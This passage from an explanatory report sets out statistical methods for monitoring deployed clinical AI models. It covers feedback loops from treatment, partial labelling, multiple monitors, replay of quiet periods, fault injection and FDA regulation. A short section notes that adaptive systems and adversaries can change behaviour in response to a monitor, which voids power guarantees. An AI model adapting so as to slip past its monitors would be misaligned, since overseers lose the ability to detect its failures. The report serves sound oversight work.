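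Another approach gives more weight to patients who received an unusual treatment. If doctors leave 20% of flagged patients untreated, say 40 of 200, each untreated patient counts as five, so the 40 represent all 200. The hospital has to know the treatment probabilities, either from assigning treatment at random or from estimating them during an initial period. The method fails if doctors treat every flagged patient, because there are no untreated patients to weight.

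*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared several such methods for a simulated readmission model. A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was sometimes the fastest to raise an alarm and sometimes among the slowest. Its fast alarms were partly luck, because treatment had lowered the model's apparent accuracy before the model deteriorated. Among the methods that allowed for treatment, the most powerful checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme in any of a few patient groups. It needed no weights and worked about as well with ordinary hospital data as with randomized treatment. Feng and colleagues consider it a reasonable choice for this model. With ordinary data, it assumes that the records contain everything relevant to the doctors' decisions, which the hospital cannot verify from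 those data.

Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. Faust et al. (2024) describe a Mayo Clinic model that identifies inpatients who need palliative care by predicting who will have a palliative care consultation. If staff arrange a consultation because the model gave a patient a high score, that consultation counts as evidence that the model was right.

Before launch, hospitals can run a model silently, without showing its predictions to staff, to collect outcomes that the model hasn't influenced. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a platform that requires this step for every model. After launch, a hospital could withhold predictions from staff for a small random share of patients, if an ethics board agrees. It could then use those patients to measure directly how well the model predicts outcomes it hasn't influenced.

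### When only some cases get labels

In many systems the model's output decides which cases receive a label. A hospital may do a biopsy only on patients with a positive test, and a bank may investigate only the payments its model flags. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 patients are sick, and the classifier misses 20 of them at launch and 60 later. It flags 160 patients at launch and 80 later, but half of the flagged patients are sick both times, so a monitor that has labels only for flagged patients would not detect the deterioration.

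Labelling a random sample of unflagged patients reveals the problem, because the share of them who are sick rises from 2.4% to 6.5%. A test at the 5% level can detect this rise with 95% power from about 250 labels. The same principle applies when a second AI model judges the outputs of the first. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that clinicians review both outputs that the judge rejected and outputs that it accepted. It also recommends having the judge periodically rescore a fixed set of labelled cases, to find out whether it has changed, and score fresh cases, to check that it is still reliable for current patients.

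Some hospitals avoid the cost of labelling by extracting labels from existing records. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review, describes work by Coombs and colleagues in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and administrators inspect the cases where these disagree with an imaging model's predictions. According to the review, the extracted labels add errors. Inspecting only disagreements also misses cases where the label and the prediction are wrong in the same way, which could be common if the radiologist saw the prediction before writing the report.

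### Streams that react to the monitor

A power calculation usually assumes that the error rate rises to some level and stays there, whatever the monitor does. But spammers change their messages when a filter starts blocking them, and a model that learns from its users may change after every alarm. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that guarantees based on a fixed alternative, or on behaviour during an assessment, do not hold for a system that adapts.

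Under adaptation, the limit on false alarms can still hold, because it concerns streams in which nothing harmful happens, but the stated power and detection delay no longer hold. An operator who expects adaptation should therefore continue monitoring for as long as the model is in use, keep the authority to withdraw it, and treat a long period without alarms as evidence about that period only.

### Running many monitors

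A company with one monitor at each of twenty hospitals has the same problem as an operator who tests twenty subgroups. If each monitor has a 5% lifetime false-alarm probability and the hospitals are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is again 64%.

The company can again use a Bonferroni correction to split the error budget, giving each monitor 0.25%. This works even if the hospitals are not independent. For a betting test, it raises the wealth that triggers an alarm from 20 to 400 and doubles the minimum average number of labels needed to detect a rise from the 15% limit to 20%, from 330 to about 660 per hospital. The company can also split the budget unequally. If it gives half to the monitor at a hospital with especially vulnerable patients, the minimum there is about 410 labels, and the minimum at each of the other hospitals rises to about 730.

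False-discovery control instead limits the expected share of alarms that are false. Dolin and colleagues recommend it for deployments with many monitors, and one of the methods they name, e-BH, is easy to apply to betting tests. For twenty monitors and a 5% limit, e-BH finds the largest k for which at least k monitors have a wealth of 400/k or more, and raises an alarm for those k monitors. A monitor that raises an alarm alone still needs a wealth of 400, but if performance deteriorates at five hospitals together, a wealth of 80 at each is enough. The minimum average number of labels then falls to about 480.

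If no hospital has deteriorated, every alarm is false, and e-BH also keeps the chance of any alarm to at most 5%. It protects an individual healthy hospital less well when others have deteriorated. If ten hospitals have already met the requirement for an alarm, an eleventh triggers one at a wealth of about 36. A healthy hospital has up to a 2.75% chance of reaching this by luck, compared with 0.25% for the threshold under the equal split.

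Splitting the false-alarm budget among the monitors seems better when an alarm at a hospital leads directly to withdrawing the model there. False-discovery control suits a central team that investigates alarms and can accept that about one in twenty will be false. Neither method corrects an error that all the monitors share, such as one caused by a reference sample that is unrepresentative by chance.

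### Replaying quiet periods

The best way to find out whether these problems matter for a particular monitor is to run it on old data from a period when the model seemed to perform well. The operator needs a complete record of that period, such as the one kept by the PACS-AI platform, which logs the inputs, outputs, time, model version and clinician's response for every prediction. The operator also needs enough labels to confirm that the model did perform well then.

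The operator can replay the data first in random order and then in the original order. Shuffling makes the cases exchangeable, so frequent alarms on shuffled data point to a mistake in the software or the threshold. If alarms are frequent only in the original order, the cause is dependence between cases or drift. When alarms change the model, the operator should also replay the complete system, as Han and Qu did, because the stored scores don't include this feedback. Some of the replayed periods should include harmless changes, such as a flu season or the opening of a new clinic, because a monitor is of little use if such changes set it off.

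How precisely the false-alarm probability can be estimated depends on the number of episodes, not the number of cases. An episode is one complete run of the monitor, from its start to its planned end or first alarm. A year of data at 1,000 cases a day contains 365,000 cases but only twelve episodes of 30 days. If none raises an alarm, the false-alarm probability per episode could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence.

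| Quiet episodes | Episodes with a false alarm | Upper limit on the false-alarm probability, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 22% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% |

By this standard, even Han and Qu's artificial control, with one alarm in 60 runs, does not confirm a 5% limit, and they say that 60 runs are too few to certify it. Neither overlapping stretches of the same data nor twenty hospitals that all received the same software update during the period count as separate episodes. The operator must also count every run, whereas the published results for D3M leave out runs with too many false alarms.

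Most operators don't have 60 independent months of data, but they can create more streams by joining randomly chosen weeks of old data, which preserves dependence within each week. These streams help find faults, but they contain only changes that occurred in the original weeks, so they can't confirm the false-alarm rate under a new kind of harmless shift.

### Injecting known degradations

To measure a monitor's power to detect deterioration, the operator can introduce a known fault into old data and record whether and when the monitor raises an alarm. For example, if a classifier has a 10% error rate, marking a random one in nine of its correct answers as wrong raises the rate to 20%. If the monitor raises no alarm when the old data is replayed unchanged, that does not show it would detect a fault.

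Random errors are the easiest to detect because they are spread evenly over the stream. Real faults are more likely to affect one clinic or one scanner, or to grow slowly. The operator should inject faults like these too, and start some of them after a long period of good performance, when the running-risk test is slow to detect them. Changing only the stored labels does not test a label-free monitor, which cannot detect concept shift. To test one, the operator has to change the inputs in a way that causes real errors, for example by adding noise to images and running the model again.

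Detection rates measured by injecting faults need confidence bounds, just as false alarm rates do. If the monitor detects 54 of 60 independent injected faults, its measured power is 90%, but at 95% confidence its true power could be as low as 81%. Detecting 59 out of 59 is just enough to establish a power of at least 95% at the same confidence. These figures apply only to the kinds of fault the operator thought to inject.

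### Clinical practice and regulation

Hospitals rarely monitor models in this way. Dolin and colleagues describe current practice as manual and sporadic, with clinicians occasionally checking a model's average performance. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* reports that radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI-enabled devices the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized by December 2025, and that many of these systems have only limited monitoring. It suggests that policymakers consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring.

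The FDA encourages monitoring, but most of its advice about it is not binding. Its guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their use has been a draft since January 2025. An earlier FDA list made finishing the guidance a second-tier priority, but on October 1, 2026, the agency moved it to the top tier for the following twelve months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

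A separate guidance document, final since August 2025, covers predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer get approval in advance for specified updates to a model. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, advises manufacturers to include protocols for testing and monitoring the updates, and to make the changes exactly as planned. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes the guidance as nonbinding recommendations. A manufacturer can choose not to have a plan, but it must follow one to make those updates without a new submission.

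The FDA is still gathering opinions on what monitoring should involve. In September 2025 it asked for comments on performance measures, monitoring tools and the events that should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices*. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The paper sets no current requirements (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026), but it raises the possibility that manufacturers will have to monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as their own product. It attracted more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

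None of this appears to require US manufacturers in general to run a monitor with a stated false-alarm rate and power. Dolin and colleagues argue that statistically valid testing should be standard because patients may already have been harmed by the time clinicians notice a decline, and because tests with explicit error rates are reproducible, unlike informal checks. They note that the FDA's guidelines for medical software already emphasize statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance.

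The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This would protect patients only if the monitor had enough statistical power to detect the harms that the agency did not rule out before approval.

The main objection to a mandate is the amount of labelling it would require. At 20 labelled cases a day, a small hospital needs a month to collect the 624 labels for a single test, and tests for rare failures or small patient groups would take far longer. Vendors could reduce this burden by pooling labels across hospitals, though a pooled test might miss a problem at one of them. A mandate could also be too weak if it required only a limit on false alarms, because a manufacturer could comply with a monitor that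 has no power to detect deterioration, or cite a theorem whose assumptions its data violate. Dolin and colleagues themselves assume that cases within each period are independent, an assumption that clustered hospital data often violate.

A requirement would be more useful if it specified the smallest deterioration the monitor must detect, the time allowed to detect it, and the acceptable false alarm rate. The manufacturer would then have to support all three by replaying data from quiet periods and injecting faults. The case for such a rule seems strong for models whose errors can seriously injure patients.
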